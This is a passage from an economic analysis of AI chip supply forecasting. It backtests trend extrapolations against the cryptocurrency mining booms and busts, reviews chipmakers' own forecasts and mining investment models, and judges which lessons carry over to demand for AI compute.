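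A chip's accounting life matters less for forecasting supply than for calculating profits. A fully depreciated chip can keep running for years, and a chip can sit idle while its owner is still depreciating it. The depreciation schedule affects supply mainly through the owner's finances, because a company that has to write off its chips early reports lower profits and may find it harder to borrow for the next purchase.

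### Four-year and eight-year lives

The importance of the assumed working life depends on later purchases. Suppose purchases of AI chips have been growing 2.5-fold a year and reach 100 units of computing power in the peak year. The installed base at the end of that year is 162 units if chips last four years and 167 if they last eight. The table shows the installed base four years later.

| Purchases after the peak year | Four-year life | Eight-year life |
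|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 6,344 | 6,506 |
| Stay at 100 a year | 400 | 562 |
| Fall to 20 a year | 80 | 242 |

Doubling the chips' life from four to eight years adds under 3% to the installed base if purchases keep growing, but triples it after purchases fall 80%. With a four-year life, the base would edge up to 180 units in the second year of the bust, then halve in the fourth year, when the chips from the peak year retire. With an eight-year life, it would keep growing for six years after purchases fell.

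A forecaster can choose between these lives by comparing rents with running costs. TheEnergyMag estimated that CoreWeave was paying about $322 per megawatt-hour for data-centre space and power. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that is 42 cents an hour for an H100, which rented for $2.35 in March 2026. If H100 rents fell by 87.7%, as Ethereum miners' earnings did with the Merge, they would be 29 cents. An owner who had to pay for hosting would then switch the chip off. But an owner already committed to paying for the space would keep it running, because switching it off would save only the electricity, about 13 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many H100s would therefore stay in use after such a fall, at least until their owners' leases ran out.

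Scarce power can shorten the time chips stay in use. If a company cannot get more electricity, it gains by replacing old chips with newer ones that do more work per watt, even while the old ones are profitable. The old chips stay in the installed base only if someone else has cheap power to run them. An eight-year life is therefore more plausible in a slump that leaves data centres half empty, and a four-year life in a boom that fills them. The choice of lifetime affects the total least in a boom.

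## Testing trend extrapolations against the record

Forecasts of AI compute supply depend far less on whether chips last four years or eight than on whether purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year. A backtest can show how far to trust such a growth rate by applying a forecasting method at an earlier date, using only what people knew then, and comparing the forecast with what happened.

### Setting up the test

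The forecaster should choose start dates by a rule fixed in advance, because almost any method looks good if the start date is chosen to suit it. The start dates here are January 2018, when ether peaked at about $1,400, and January 2019, by which time it had lost more than 90% of that value.

At each date the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the last eight quarters, which is the same as assuming constant percentage growth. Eight quarters cover two Christmas seasons, so the holiday rush does not look like a trend. If the fitted line has reached $F_0$ at the start date and rises by $b$ a quarter, the forecast for $h$ quarters later, and its error against the actual figure $A_h$, are

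$$F_h = F_0 \times e^{bh} \qquad \text{error} = \frac{F_h}{A_h} - 1$$

A forecast of twice the outcome has an error of +100%, but a forecast of half the outcome has an error of −50%, so percentage errors make underestimates look smaller than they are.

### Nvidia's gaming revenue

Most of the quarterly figures come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Earnings for Q1 FY 2018* and *NVIDIA Announces Record Q1 FY 2019 Results*. The rest are calculated by subtraction, using the annual totals in YCharts' *NVIDIA Corp (NVDA)* and the 52% growth that the SEC reported for the summer of 2017.

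In the eight quarters to January 2018, gaming revenue was $687 million, $780 million, $1,245 million, $1,348 million, $1,027 million, $1,186 million, $1,561 million and $1,739 million. The fitted line rises 12.0% a quarter and reaches $1,706 million in the last of those quarters. The forecast for the next quarter is 1,706 × 1.120, or $1,912 million. For four quarters ahead it is 1,706 × 1.576, and for eight quarters 1,706 × 2.484. The same steps applied to the eight quarters to January 2019 give growth of 2.3% a quarter. The last column gives the error from assuming that revenue would stay at its latest value.

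| Start | Quarters ahead | Trend forecast ($ million) | Actual ($ million) | Trend error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 1 | 1,912 | 1,723 | +11% | +1% |
| January 2018 | 4 | 2,689 | 954 | +182% | +82% |
| January 2018 | 8 | 4,238 | 1,491 | +184% | +17% |
| January 2019 | 1 | 1,581 | 1,060 | +49% | −10% |
| January 2019 | 4 | 1,691 | 1,491 | +13% | −36% |
| January 2019 | 8 | 1,851 | 2,495 | −26% | −62% |

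For forecasts made at the boom date, assuming no change was more accurate at every horizon than extrapolating the trend. For forecasts made at the bust date, the trend was more accurate at four and eight quarters, because its window included both the boom and the crash and so gave a fair idea of normal sales. Part of the final error arises because the quarter to January 2021 had 14 weeks, as Our World in Data notes. Scaling it to 13 weeks cuts the error from −26% to −20%.

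Annual sales matter more to a compute forecast than quarterly sales, since the year's total is added to the installed base. The next table sums the quarterly forecasts and includes a third start date, January 2022, using quarterly figures from YCharts' *NVIDIA Corp (NVDA)*. By then gaming revenue had been growing 13.8% a quarter, and ether was two months past its record price.

| Start | First year: forecast and actual ($ billion) | Error | Second year: forecast and actual ($ billion) | Error |
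|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 9.1 and 6.2 | +46% | 14.4 and 5.5 | +161% |
| January 2019 | 6.5 and 5.5 | +19% | 7.2 and 7.8 | −8% |
| January 2022 | 21.3 and 9.1 | +135% | 35.7 and 10.5 | +242% |

Miners were only part of the reason for the misses from 2018 and 2022. The Chinese economy and the PC slump also hurt sales, and a forecaster has to allow for bad luck of every kind.

### Ethereum's hashrate

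The hashrate was hard to forecast after a bust, even though it measures hardware in use and so should be steadier than sales. In February 2020, two years after ether's peak, a cautious forecaster might have expected the network to stay the same size. A year later it was 2.24 times as large, so that forecast would have been 55% too low, and a forecast of 20% growth would have been 46% too low.

Ethereum's hashrate peaked at about 1,074 terahashes a second and had fallen to 874 by the eve of the Merge, which ended mining on the network. A forecaster who expected growth to continue from the peak at 2.24-fold a year, or 22% a quarter, would have predicted about 1,314 terahashes a second for the next quarter, which was 50% too high. A forecast of no change would have been 23% too high. Four and eight quarters after the peak, the hashrate was zero, so the percentage error is undefined.

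No growth rate fitted to past hashrates could have accounted for the Merge, which ended Ethereum mining, though everyone in the trade knew it was coming. Halving the trend forecast to reflect an even chance of the Merge within a year would also have been wrong, because the hashrate was going to be either near the trend or zero. A known event of this kind needs two forecasts, one in which it happens and one in which it doesn't, each with a probability.

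### TSMC's forecasts in 2018 and 2026

TSMC sees orders months before anyone outside the industry does. Each quarter it updates its forecast of full-year revenue growth in US dollars. The two years in this table are useful to compare.

| Forecast made in | Growth in 2018 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 10–15% | Close to 30% |
| April | About 10% | Above 30% |
| July | High single digits | Slightly above 40% |
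| October | 6.5% | About 44% |

The January 2018 figure comes from Clarke, and the October 2018 figure comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC cuts 2018 sales target; Q4 revenue growth forecast at 10%* (2018). The October 2026 figure also comes from Focus Taiwan. TSMC gave the others on its earnings calls.

The midpoint of TSMC's January 2018 growth forecast was six points above the October figure, a gap of about $1.9 billion on 2017 revenue of roughly $32 billion. Mining cannot explain the whole gap, because at the 2017 rate of $350–400 million a quarter, losing every miner for a year would have cost TSMC about $1.5 billion. In April TSMC blamed both weak smartphone sales and mining, but in July it blamed mining alone and said smartphone demand had improved slightly. Liu had already told investors in January that TSMC found it difficult to forecast mining demand far ahead.

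In 2026 the error went the other way. TSMC's revenue had grown 35.9% in 2025, and in January the company forecast slightly slower growth for 2026. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion, which brought the total for the first nine months to about $122.8 billion, as much as in all of 2025. If growth for the year reaches 44%, the January forecast will have put revenue about 10% too low.

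In both years, every revision went in the same direction as the one before. A forecaster who adjusts fully to news should be as likely to revise up next time as down. TSMC adjusted only partway each time, so an outsider who saw the April 2018 cut or the April 2026 increase could reasonably have expected another.

Assuming that TSMC's revenue will grow at the previous year's rate has sometimes been more accurate than the company's own full-year forecasts. Revenue grew 9.1% in 2017, and assuming the same for 2018 would have given a forecast 2.4% too high, while the middle of the company's January range was 5.6% too high. Repeating 2025's growth gives a 2026 forecast about 6% too low, compared with 10% for the company's. But the method fails badly when the cycle turns. Revenue grew by about a third in 2022 and then fell by about 9% in 2023. Repeating the 2022 rate would have given a forecast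 about 46% too high, while TSMC, which had expected slight growth, was about 10% too high.

TSMC's knowledge of its own business helps its forecasts much more over a single quarter than over longer periods. In January 2018 it forecast revenue of $8.4–8.5 billion for the quarter and earned $8.46 billion. A forecast that repeated the previous quarter's 10% growth would have been about 20% too high, because phone makers buy fewer chips after Christmas. In 2026 TSMC's revenue was about 2% above the midpoint of its forecast range for the first quarter and 3% above it for the third.

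TSMC's longer forecasts have been too low. In April 2018 Ho expected revenue to grow 5–10% a year in the long term and capital spending to stay at $10–12 billion a year for the next few years. Revenue grew about 18% a year between 2017 and 2025, and capital spending averaged $33 billion in 2021 and 2022, about three times the plan. In January 2026 TSMC raised its five-year forecast for AI chip revenue growth to the mid-to-high 50s percent a year. In July Wei said only that growth would be higher than TSMC had previously forecast.

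### Nvidia's forecasts in two busts

Nvidia gives investors a revenue forecast for the current quarter, usually with a margin of 2% either way. On 15 November 2018, more than two weeks into the quarter, it forecast $2.7 billion (Howse, 2018). On 28 January, the day after the quarter ended, it cut the forecast to $2.20 billion, and the final result was $2.21 billion (NVIDIA, 2019). The November forecast was 22% too high, more than ten times the stated margin.

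Nvidia had already allowed for the unsold mid-range cards when it made that forecast. Morris (2019) reported in *Nvidia Slashes Fourth Quarter Guidance, Citing China's Economy* that the company blamed the shortfall on weaker demand for gaming and data-centre chips and on a worsening economy, especially in China. Although Nvidia knew about the glut, its size and the damage from other causes were still hard to estimate.

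The 2022 bust followed the same pattern. Nvidia forecast revenue of $8.10 billion for the quarter to May (Williamson, 2022, *Nvidia Financial Report Released, Strong Results, -77% in Crypto Mining Chips Revenue*), and the result was $8.29 billion (Peddie, *Nvidia Q1 FY23 results*). It forecast $8.10 billion again for the quarter to July, but revenue was $6.70 billion, so the forecast was 21% too high. Nvidia announced the shortfall early, on 8 August, in preliminary results reproduced by TechPowerUp. In June, Counterpoint Research had predicted in *Nvidia's Data Center Segment Becomes its Biggest Revenue Contributor for Q1 2022* (2022) that gaming revenue would decline that quarter, and it fell 44%.

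Even so, Nvidia's forecasts were closer both times than a forecast of no change from the previous quarter, which would have been 44% too high in January 2019 and 24% too high in July 2022. An insider's quarterly forecast is the best available, but in a bust it can be wrong by a fifth.

Forecasts for a single product were much worse. Nvidia's forecast for its mining-only CMP cards was 68% too low in their first quarter. For the next quarter, Nvidia expected sales of $400 million and got $266 million, according to Blockworks' *With Slow Mining Sales is Nvidia an Ethereum Macro Proxy?*, so that forecast was 50% too high. Sales for the year totaled $550 million, which means the remaining two quarters brought in only $129 million combined.

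### Omdia's 2026 forecast and the price of memory

In January 2026, the research firm Omdia forecast that revenue for the whole chip industry would grow 30.7% that year and pass $1 trillion, according to its *AI Drives Semiconductor Revenues Past $1 Trillion for the First Time*. Omdia raised the growth forecast to 62.7% in April, and its *AI Demand Drives 94.1% Surge in Semiconductor Forecast for 2026* raised it again in July.

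Semiconductor sales have kept pace with the latest forecast. *Semiconductor Market Surpasses $300bn Quarterly Revenue in 1Q26* (Omdia, 2026) puts first-quarter revenue at $319 billion, and *Global semiconductor revenue hits record US$425B in 2Q26* (Chen, 2026) puts second-quarter revenue at $425 billion. If quarterly revenue stays at the second-quarter level, the year's total will be about $1.6 trillion.

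Most of the jump from 30.7% to 94.1% comes from higher memory prices, so a compute forecaster would be badly wrong to read it as a tripling of growth in chip output. Gartner (2026) expects memory makers to earn $837 billion in 2026, or 54% of the industry's revenue, up from 27% in 2025. Total revenue of $1.6 trillion and growth of 94.1% imply that the industry earned about $820 billion in 2025. On those figures, memory revenue would nearly quadruple while revenue from all other chips would rise by something like 20–27%, a little below Omdia's January forecast for the whole market. Factories are not making four times as much memory, and Gartner credits stronger prices as well as AI investment.

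### Scoring the AI compute forecasts

We can now check Dean's April 2025 forecast against Epoch AI's estimates for one full year and, provisionally, for a second. If chipmakers had sold 20 million H100 equivalents in total by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, they added about 13 million that year. If yearly additions then grew 2.5-fold, they would reach about 33 million in 2026.

| Millions of H100e | Dean | From Epoch AI's estimates | Error |
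|---|---|---|---|
| New compute in 2025 | 11 | 13 | −18% |
| New compute in 2026 | 25 | 33 | −25% |
| All compute sold by end of 2025 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| All compute sold by end of 2026 | 45 | 53 | −16% |

The perfect score for the end of 2025 is partly luck. Dean assumed a larger stock at the end of 2024 (9 million H100e sold) than Epoch AI's figures imply (about 7 million) and slower growth after that, and the two errors cancelled.

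The 2026 errors could still change a lot. If additions only double this year, Dean's figure of 25 million will be about 6% too low. If the total triples again, as Epoch AI expected in May, the figure will be 38% too low. Epoch AI's own estimates also have errors, such as the 15% miss for Blackwell chips.

This is a good result for a forecast that relied on a guess, and the guess made it more accurate. Dean assumed that packaging and memory makers would double capacity. If Dean had instead trusted their plans to expand 1.6-fold, the forecast for new compute would have been about 9 million H100e in 2025 and 16 million in 2026, or 32% and 51% too low.

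TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, so extrapolating the 2024 rate would have overestimated capacity at the end of 2025 by 37%. The suppliers' plans, which implied 1.6-fold growth, were 16% too low. A forecaster with no better information could have taken the geometric mean of the two growth rates and predicted 2.04-fold growth, close to the actual 1.9-fold. One year of data on one input is weak evidence for a rule, but combining the two forecasts makes sense because suppliers plan cautiously and extrapolation doesn't account for how long tools take to arrive.

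Other published projections have not reached their target dates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects a two-million-chip system in 2030, and Dean's projected 40-fold increase for the leading company runs to the end of 2027.

### Which series keep to a trend

Hardware sales swing more than the amount of hardware in use, because buyers who stop buying usually keep running the machines they have. In 2022 ether's price fell 79% from its peak and Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 44% in one quarter, but Ethereum's hashrate had fallen only 18.6% by just before the Merge. In August 2026, after bitcoin's price fell and many miners moved into AI, Bitcoin's hashrate was about 17% below its peak.

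Although the stock's level may be steady, its growth rate is not. Bitcoin's difficulty grew by an average of 13.7% every two weeks up to 2017, according to Taylor, or about 28-fold a year. Those years included the one-time move from home computers to GPUs and then to ASICs. The network made 6 quintillion guesses a second in July 2017, and two more years at the old rate would have taken it to about 4,800 quintillion. In 2025 it was making roughly 1,000 quintillion, which is growth of less than twofold a year. Forecasters extrapolating a stock therefore need to check whether the period they use includes a change that can happen only once. For AI chips, the rush of 2023 is an obvious candidate, since additions grew sixfold that year.

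Performance per dollar is the steadiest of these series over a decade or more. AI Impacts' street prices give nearly the same growth rate with or without the 2017–18 boom, and forecasts eight quarters ahead at the two rates differ by less than 2%. Over short periods, extrapolating performance per dollar works no better than extrapolating sales. For AI chips, it grew 6% a year up to mid-2024, and a forecast extending that rate to the end of 2025 would have been about 60% too low, because performance per dollar jumps when Nvidia releases a new generation.

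### How wide the range should be

The three gaming backtests, Dean's forecast and the companies' own predictions give a rough range for how far new AI chip supply, measured in computing power, might differ from a forecast. In the first year, actual sales were 43% to 84% of the gaming forecasts, and new AI compute was about 121% of Dean's. In the second year, the gaming figures were 29% to 108%, and the provisional AI figure is 133%. Nvidia's revenue was 82% of its forecast in the quarter to January 2019, during the bust, and 123% in the quarter to July 2023, during the rush for H100s ($13.51 billion against a forecast of $11.0 billion).

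The table shows these figures rounded outwards and converted to the installed base. The conversion assumes the forecast base triples each year and ignores retirements. With these assumptions, new chips make up 24% of the forecast base after three months, two-thirds after one year and eight-ninths after two.

| Period | New chips, as a share of forecast | Installed base at the end, as a share of forecast |
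|---|---|---|
| Next quarter | 80–125% | 95–106% |
| Next year | 40–125% | 60–117% |
| Year after next | 30–135% | 40–129% |

These ranges describe past outcomes and are not confidence intervals, because they rest on a handful of cases and two of the three gaming forecasts began near a peak in the price of ether. A forecaster who thinks a collapse in AI spending is unlikely can give the low end little weight, but Nvidia's 2% margin is a reason not to drop it entirely.

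The ranges for the next two years are lopsided because makers can sell only what their factories and suppliers can produce. Over a year, that seldom goes far beyond plan, even when demand exceeds the forecast. No similar limit keeps sales from falling when demand is weaker than forecast, so the range for a forecast made during a boom should extend much further below the central figure than above it.

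## Judging which lessons carry over to AI

The low ends of those ranges come from years when miners stopped buying. They are useful for forecasting AI compute supply only if AI companies could stop buying for similar reasons, so a forecaster has to compare what made mining cards worth buying with what makes AI chips worth buying.

### What a miner can afford to pay for a card

Suppose a network pays out coins worth $20 million a day and 10 million identical cards share them. Each card earns $2 a day. If it draws 120 watts and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses $0.29 of electricity a day, which leaves its owner $1.71. At that rate, the owner recovers the price of a $500 card in about 290 days.

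If the coin's price doubles before any new cards arrive, each card earns $4 a day and its owner keeps $3.71 after paying for electricity. A miner who is still willing to wait 290 days to recover the purchase price can now pay about $1,080 for a card. The price the miner can pay more than doubles because the electricity bill stays the same.

The higher income lasts only until other miners get their cards. Once 20 million cards are running, each earns $2 again, and a card that cost $1,080 takes about 630 days to pay for itself. Everything the new cards earn comes out of the other cards' earnings, but a buyer has no reason to count that loss because other people bear it.

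The same arithmetic explains why miners kept their cards running in a slump. The payout in the example has to fall 86%, to $2.9 million a day, before a card stops covering its electricity. Ether fell slightly less than that in 2022.

### Prat and Walter on when miners buy

The 290 days are only an assumption. Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, worked out how much income miners should require before buying. A buyer in their model knows that bitcoin's price may fall, that rivals will add machines, and that later machines will cost less per unit of hashrate. The buyer cannot undo the purchase, because an ASIC has no use outside mining.

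Under these conditions nobody buys until the income from a unit of hashrate reaches a certain ceiling. Then a wave of purchases raises the difficulty and pushes income back down. Below the ceiling, miners buy nothing and keep the machines they have. If $V_t$ is the dollar value of the coins and fees paid out, $A_t$ the hashrate that a dollar buys compared with the starting date, and $B$ the ceiling on that date, the network's hashrate is

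$$H_t = \max\left(H_{t-1},\ \frac{V_t \times A_t}{B}\right)$$

Prat and Walter estimated that the cost of a unit of hashrate fell about 53% a year from October 2014 to March 2017. At that rate, if the payout halved and stayed there, miners would buy no new machines for 11 months, until machines were cheap enough to make up for the lost income.

Putting Prat and Walter's estimates for that period into their formula for the ceiling gives a yearly income of about 106% of a machine's total cost, including all its future electricity. A miner should buy only when current income would cover that cost in about 11 months. If bitcoin's price had grown at the same average rate without fluctuating, 86% would have been enough, which is the sum of the 10% interest rate they assumed and the 76% continuous rate at which a machine's income shrinks. Fluctuations raise the required income in this model because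 new machines limit owners' gains when the price rises, but owners bear the full loss when it falls.

Prat and Walter's model tracked the hashrate closely from 2011 to early 2013 and again from late 2014 to 2017, with only two parameters fitted in each period. When they fitted the parameters to just the first part of the later period, the model also predicted the rest well. They left out the 20 months in between, when miners switched to ASICs and costs fell too fast for the model's assumption of steady progress.

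The model was inaccurate around July 2016, when the reward per block halved, because real miners had anticipated the halving. It could not reproduce falls in hashrate because its miners never switch machines off. When bitcoin's price jumped 30% or more in a day, miners' income stayed above the model's ceiling for a while because manufacturers could not deliver machines fast enough.

Forecasters should not make too much of the model's good fit, because Prat and Walter gave it bitcoin's actual price. The model converts a price into an amount of hardware, so anyone using it to forecast hardware has to forecast the price first.

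### Yaish and Zohar on why volatility can help a miner

Yaish and Zohar reached the opposite conclusion about volatility in *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing* (2020). They treated a mining machine as a bundle of options, since in each period the owner can either pay for electricity and receive coins or leave the machine off and pay nothing.

In their example, bitcoin costs $400 today and will either double or halve tomorrow. A machine can mine one bitcoin tomorrow using $250 of electricity. If the price is $800, the owner runs the machine and makes $550. If it is $200, the owner leaves the machine off. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the average gain is $275, but the right to use the machine is worth only $183, because anyone can get the same result by combining $183 of their own money with a $183 loan (interest-free in this example) to buy eleven-twelfths of a bitcoin. After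 repaying the loan, that person has $550 if the price doubles and nothing if it halves.

The same method shows that volatility makes the right more valuable. The right would be worth $150 if bitcoin were certain to stay at $400, but about $238 if bitcoin could either triple or fall to a third of that price. Bigger swings raise the possible gain, while the possible loss stays at zero.

Yaish and Zohar applied the method to the Antminer S9 and found that its price on Amazon was higher than its value. The price was closer to a naive estimate that assumed bitcoin would keep rising at its recent rate. A portfolio of bitcoin and bonds built to imitate the machine would have earned more. They also estimated that an S9 bought in June 2019 would have been worth 16% more if volatility had been at its historical peak, and that a month's delay in delivery could cut a machine's value by 30%.

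The two models give different results because each omits a factor that drives the other's result. In Prat and Walter's model, new machines cap miners' gains, but owners cannot switch off their machines to limit losses. In Yaish and Zohar's model, owners can switch off, but the hashrate grows at a steady rate however high bitcoin's price goes. Yaish and Zohar's assumption about hashrate is closer to the truth in the months before manufacturers can deliver new machines, and Prat and Walter's is closer over several years.

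The option to switch off is worth little to the owner of an AI chip, because electricity costs only about 6% of what an H100 rented for in March 2026. If electricity were 6% of the reward in the bitcoin example, or $22, the owner would run the machine at either bitcoin price, and the machine would be worth $378 whether bitcoin's swings were large or small.

A delivery delay also costs an AI buyer less than it cost a miner. If rents fell as fast as the cost of new computing power, which has dropped by a third a year, a chip would lose about 3% of its earning power in a month, compared with up to 30% for the S9 mining machine. That helps explain why miners paid several times the list price for immediate delivery, while Nvidia's AI chips seem to have sold for close to their normal price even in a shortage.

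### Six points of comparison

Prat and Walter regard Bitcoin mining as an ideal laboratory for economists. Anyone can enter, every miner faces the same problem, two machines earn twice as much as one, Bitcoin's rules determine how income changes as machines are added, and all the data are public. The market for AI compute does not fully meet any of these conditions. The table compares the two markets on the points that matter most for supply.

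| | Mining | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Fixed in coins, so it moves with the coin's price | Not fixed, and depends on how much more customers use when compute gets cheaper |
| Buyers | Hobbyists and firms, mostly unknown to chipmakers | A few very large companies and many smaller ones |
| Finance | Mining income, in large part | Profits at the largest companies, loans and investors' money at others |
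| Contracts | Mostly one-off purchases | Rentals and leases that last for years |
| Share of TSMC's revenue | 4–5% in mid-2017 | Nearly a fifth in 2025 |
| Scarce input | Finished cards, then wafers | Packaging and memory, with wafers, tools and power also tight |

### Whether revenue grows with compute

In mining, doubling the hardware halves the income of each machine. In AI, the result depends on how strongly customers respond to price, measured by the elasticity of demand $\varepsilon$. If the amount of compute grows by a factor $m$ and nothing else changes, total revenue changes by a factor of

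$$m^{\,1 - 1/\varepsilon}$$

In mining, $\varepsilon$ equals 1 by rule. Applying a miner's payback calculation to an AI chip shows how much $\varepsilon$ matters. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. At a rent of $2.35 an hour, minus 42 cents an hour for space and power, it earned $46 a day, enough to recover its price in about 560 days, not counting its share of the server and network costs. The table shows what would happen if the amount of compute doubled.

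| Elasticity of demand | Total revenue | H100 rent per hour | Days to pay back $26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up 41% | $1.66 | 870 |
| 1, as in mining | Unchanged | $1.18 | 1,430 |
| 0.5 | Down 50% | $0.59 | 6,500 |

Nobody has measured this elasticity well. H100 rents rose in early 2026 because demand grew, so the rise does not show how much more customers would buy if the price fell. AI differs from mining mainly in that demand can keep growing as models improve, whereas better mining machines do not increase the number of coins that miners share.

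If demand stopped shifting, AI could look much like mining. Computing power per dollar has been growing 49% a year. At that rate, if the elasticity was 1 and customers' total spending on compute halved and stayed there, buyers would add nothing to the installed base for about 21 months under Prat and Walter's rule.

### Buyers, finance and contracts

Cryptocurrency miners were too numerous and anonymous for anyone to ask about their plans. The largest buyers of AI compute are few and publish their spending plans, so forecasters get better warning of a change. But with so few buyers, one company's decision can move the whole market.

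Large buyers also have a reason to limit their purchases that miners lacked, because a company that owns a tenth of the world's compute earns less on its existing chips when its own purchases push rents down. Competition may outweigh this, since a developer that falls behind on compute risks losing its customers.

Miners paid for much of their growth out of income. Prat and Walter (2021) found that a significant share of Bitcoin's rewards went into mining equipment. When the coin's price fell, miners had less money for new machines and less reason to buy them. The largest cloud companies, by contrast, can pay for AI chips with income from other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, which would survive an AI slump.

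Smaller AI cloud companies are in a weaker position. Together with industrial firms and other enterprises, they bought 44% of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October 2026 quarter. If they hold the same share of the roughly $850 billion in orders that Nvidia's statements imply for next year, and supply is $750 billion, cancelling half their orders would leave shipments 12% below what factories could produce. Cancelling all of them would leave shipments 37% below. These are high estimates, since many of the enterprises have sound finances, and even the larger shortfall is milder than the complete halt that the Merge caused.

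Contracts make AI demand steadier, but they protect the use of existing chips better than future chip sales. A developer that has rented a cluster for four years has to pay for it even if its plans change, so the cloud company keeps the chips running. But the developer can decline to rent the next cluster. Contracts also depend on the customer's ability to pay, and Nvidia has agreed to cover some of that risk for AI cloud companies and for OpenAI's landlords.

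### AI's weight at TSMC

TSMC said on its January 2026 call that AI accelerators, the processors that do most AI computing, made up a "high-teens" percentage of its $122 billion revenue in 2025. That is $21–23 billion, about 15 times miners' annual spending at the 2017 rate. If TSMC's growth forecasts for accelerators and for its total revenue (about 25% a year) are right, accelerators will bring in about half of its revenue by 2029.

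This difference undermines one of the clearest lessons of 2018. TSMC could refuse to build factories for miners because losing all of them would have cost it only 4–5% of its revenue. It cannot treat AI demand as a passing spike, and has been adding factories to meet it. If accelerator orders had halved in 2025, TSMC would have lost about 9% of its revenue, roughly twice the loss if every miner had left in 2017, and the share at risk is growing.

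In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, for four or more factories, but it kept some freedom to change its plans. When an analyst asked about timing, Wei said the schedule "will depend on the market situation", according to TSMC's transcript. A forecaster should count factories under construction and treat announced totals like this one as options, much like a miner's right to leave a machine switched off.

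### More inputs to run short of

Cryptocurrency miners could use many kinds of graphics cards. Someone who could not find an RTX 3080 could mine with a GTX 1060 at a lower hashrate. AI developers have fewer substitutes, because gaming cards are nearly useless for training a large model.

AI chips also need a larger number of scarce inputs at once than mining hardware did. In June 2026 Wei described bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*). He added that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply and that it was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). If four inputs each have an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all four do is only 66%. The mining booms therefore give little guidance on how often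 a planned expansion of AI compute will run late.

### TSMC's checks on AI demand

In January 2026 an analyst asked Wei whether AI was a bubble. Wei said he was "also very nervous about it", because TSMC was about to spend $52–56 billion and a careless decision would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning TSMC's customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow, and one said AI had improved its social media service. He checked their finances and found them "very rich". TSMC's own use of AI had raised its factories' productivity by 1–2%.

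Asked whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said "I do not know", though AI demand looked endless to him.

By October, TSMC had also sent teams to the United States to check data-centre construction and power supplies, and Wei said their findings were good, according to the transcript in 张. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

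These checks are much better evidence than anything TSMC had on miners, but they have limits. Customers who are short of chips have a strong reason to sound confident to the company that rations them. "Very rich" describes the largest cloud companies but not many of the smaller ones. A visit to a building site can show that there will be somewhere to install the chips, but not that anyone will pay to use them.

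The findings on construction also seem to conflict with a June report, mentioned in ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), that builders had started work on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. Both may be right if the large cloud companies are ahead of smaller developers. If the large companies are not ahead, chips will pile up in storage even while demand is strong.

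### Whether AI demand could vanish like miners' demand

People who see AI as another mining boom can make a strong case. Miners bought cards for the income they expected over the following year, and AI companies buy chips partly for models they have yet to train. Those expectations can change in a week, long before anyone uses fewer chips. Borrowed money makes a sudden stop in buying more likely. Asian chip shares fell sharply in October 2026, when investors worried that AI projects might not earn enough and that companies would struggle to finance them, especially as interest rates rose, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*.

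Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop AI chip purchases. In Prat and Walter's model without volatility, the yearly income a buyer needs, as a share of a machine's cost, is the interest rate plus the rate at which income shrinks. Income from AI chips shrinks by about 40% a year, so if the interest rate rose from 10% to 15%, the required income would rise from 50% to 55% of the cost, and rents would have to be a tenth higher. Purchases would be much more at risk if lenders refused to lend at any rate.

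The opposing case is that people already use AI and pay for it. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay on the business of AI chips, quotes executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, all saying in late 2025 that demand exceeded their supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. Rents for three-year-old H100s rose soon afterwards, which would have been odd if customers had been holding chips they did not need.

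Revenue alone doesn't show that demand for AI compute will last, because miners had revenue too. Ethereum miners earned ether every day until the Merge and could sell it for dollars. Their income depended on what speculators would pay for ether, so it could collapse even while their machines worked perfectly. How durable AI income is depends on how much of it comes from customers who would keep paying if investors lost interest. A company that uses AI to sell advertisements would keep paying, but a developer that pays its cloud bills with investors' money might have to stop. Cloud companies record payments from both as revenue.

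Stratechery also argues that TSMC's caution makes a bubble harder to create. TSMC's capital spending did not grow during the rush for H100s, so the industry could not build as much as it wanted. According to the essay, TSMC avoided the risk of empty factories but left cloud companies with the risk of losing sales when they cannot get chips. Only competition from Samsung or Intel would get TSMC to build faster.

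The argument is convincing about the shortage but is a weaker reason not to worry about a bust. TSMC refused to expand for miners in 2018, and shops still ended up with too many cards, because a fall in demand is enough to cause a glut. TSMC has also raised its budget since the essay appeared, and most of the resulting wafers will arrive in 2028 and 2029, whatever demand is by then.

The comparison with mining fits some buyers much better than others. AI cloud companies and developers that rely on outside money could stop buying as abruptly as miners did. The largest cloud companies would be more likely to slow their purchases, since they have other income and can use spare chips in their own products. AI purchases could fall as sharply as Nvidia's gaming revenue, which dropped 44% in mid-2022, but that would probably require the largest companies to cut back too.

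### Which assumptions the mining record can test

The table gives a verdict on how far the mining evidence applies to each of the five assumptions behind forecasts of AI compute. Supply timing has two rows because the answer depends on the forecast horizon.

| Assumption | Does the evidence transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold are chips used for AI | Partly | Sellers still cannot see who uses their chips, but leading AI chips have few other uses |
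| Prices measure scarcity | Fully | List prices hardly move in either market, and rents lag behind demand until almost nothing is idle |
| Supply responds within a known time: the first few months | Fully | Foundries need about as long to make an AI chip as a gaming chip |
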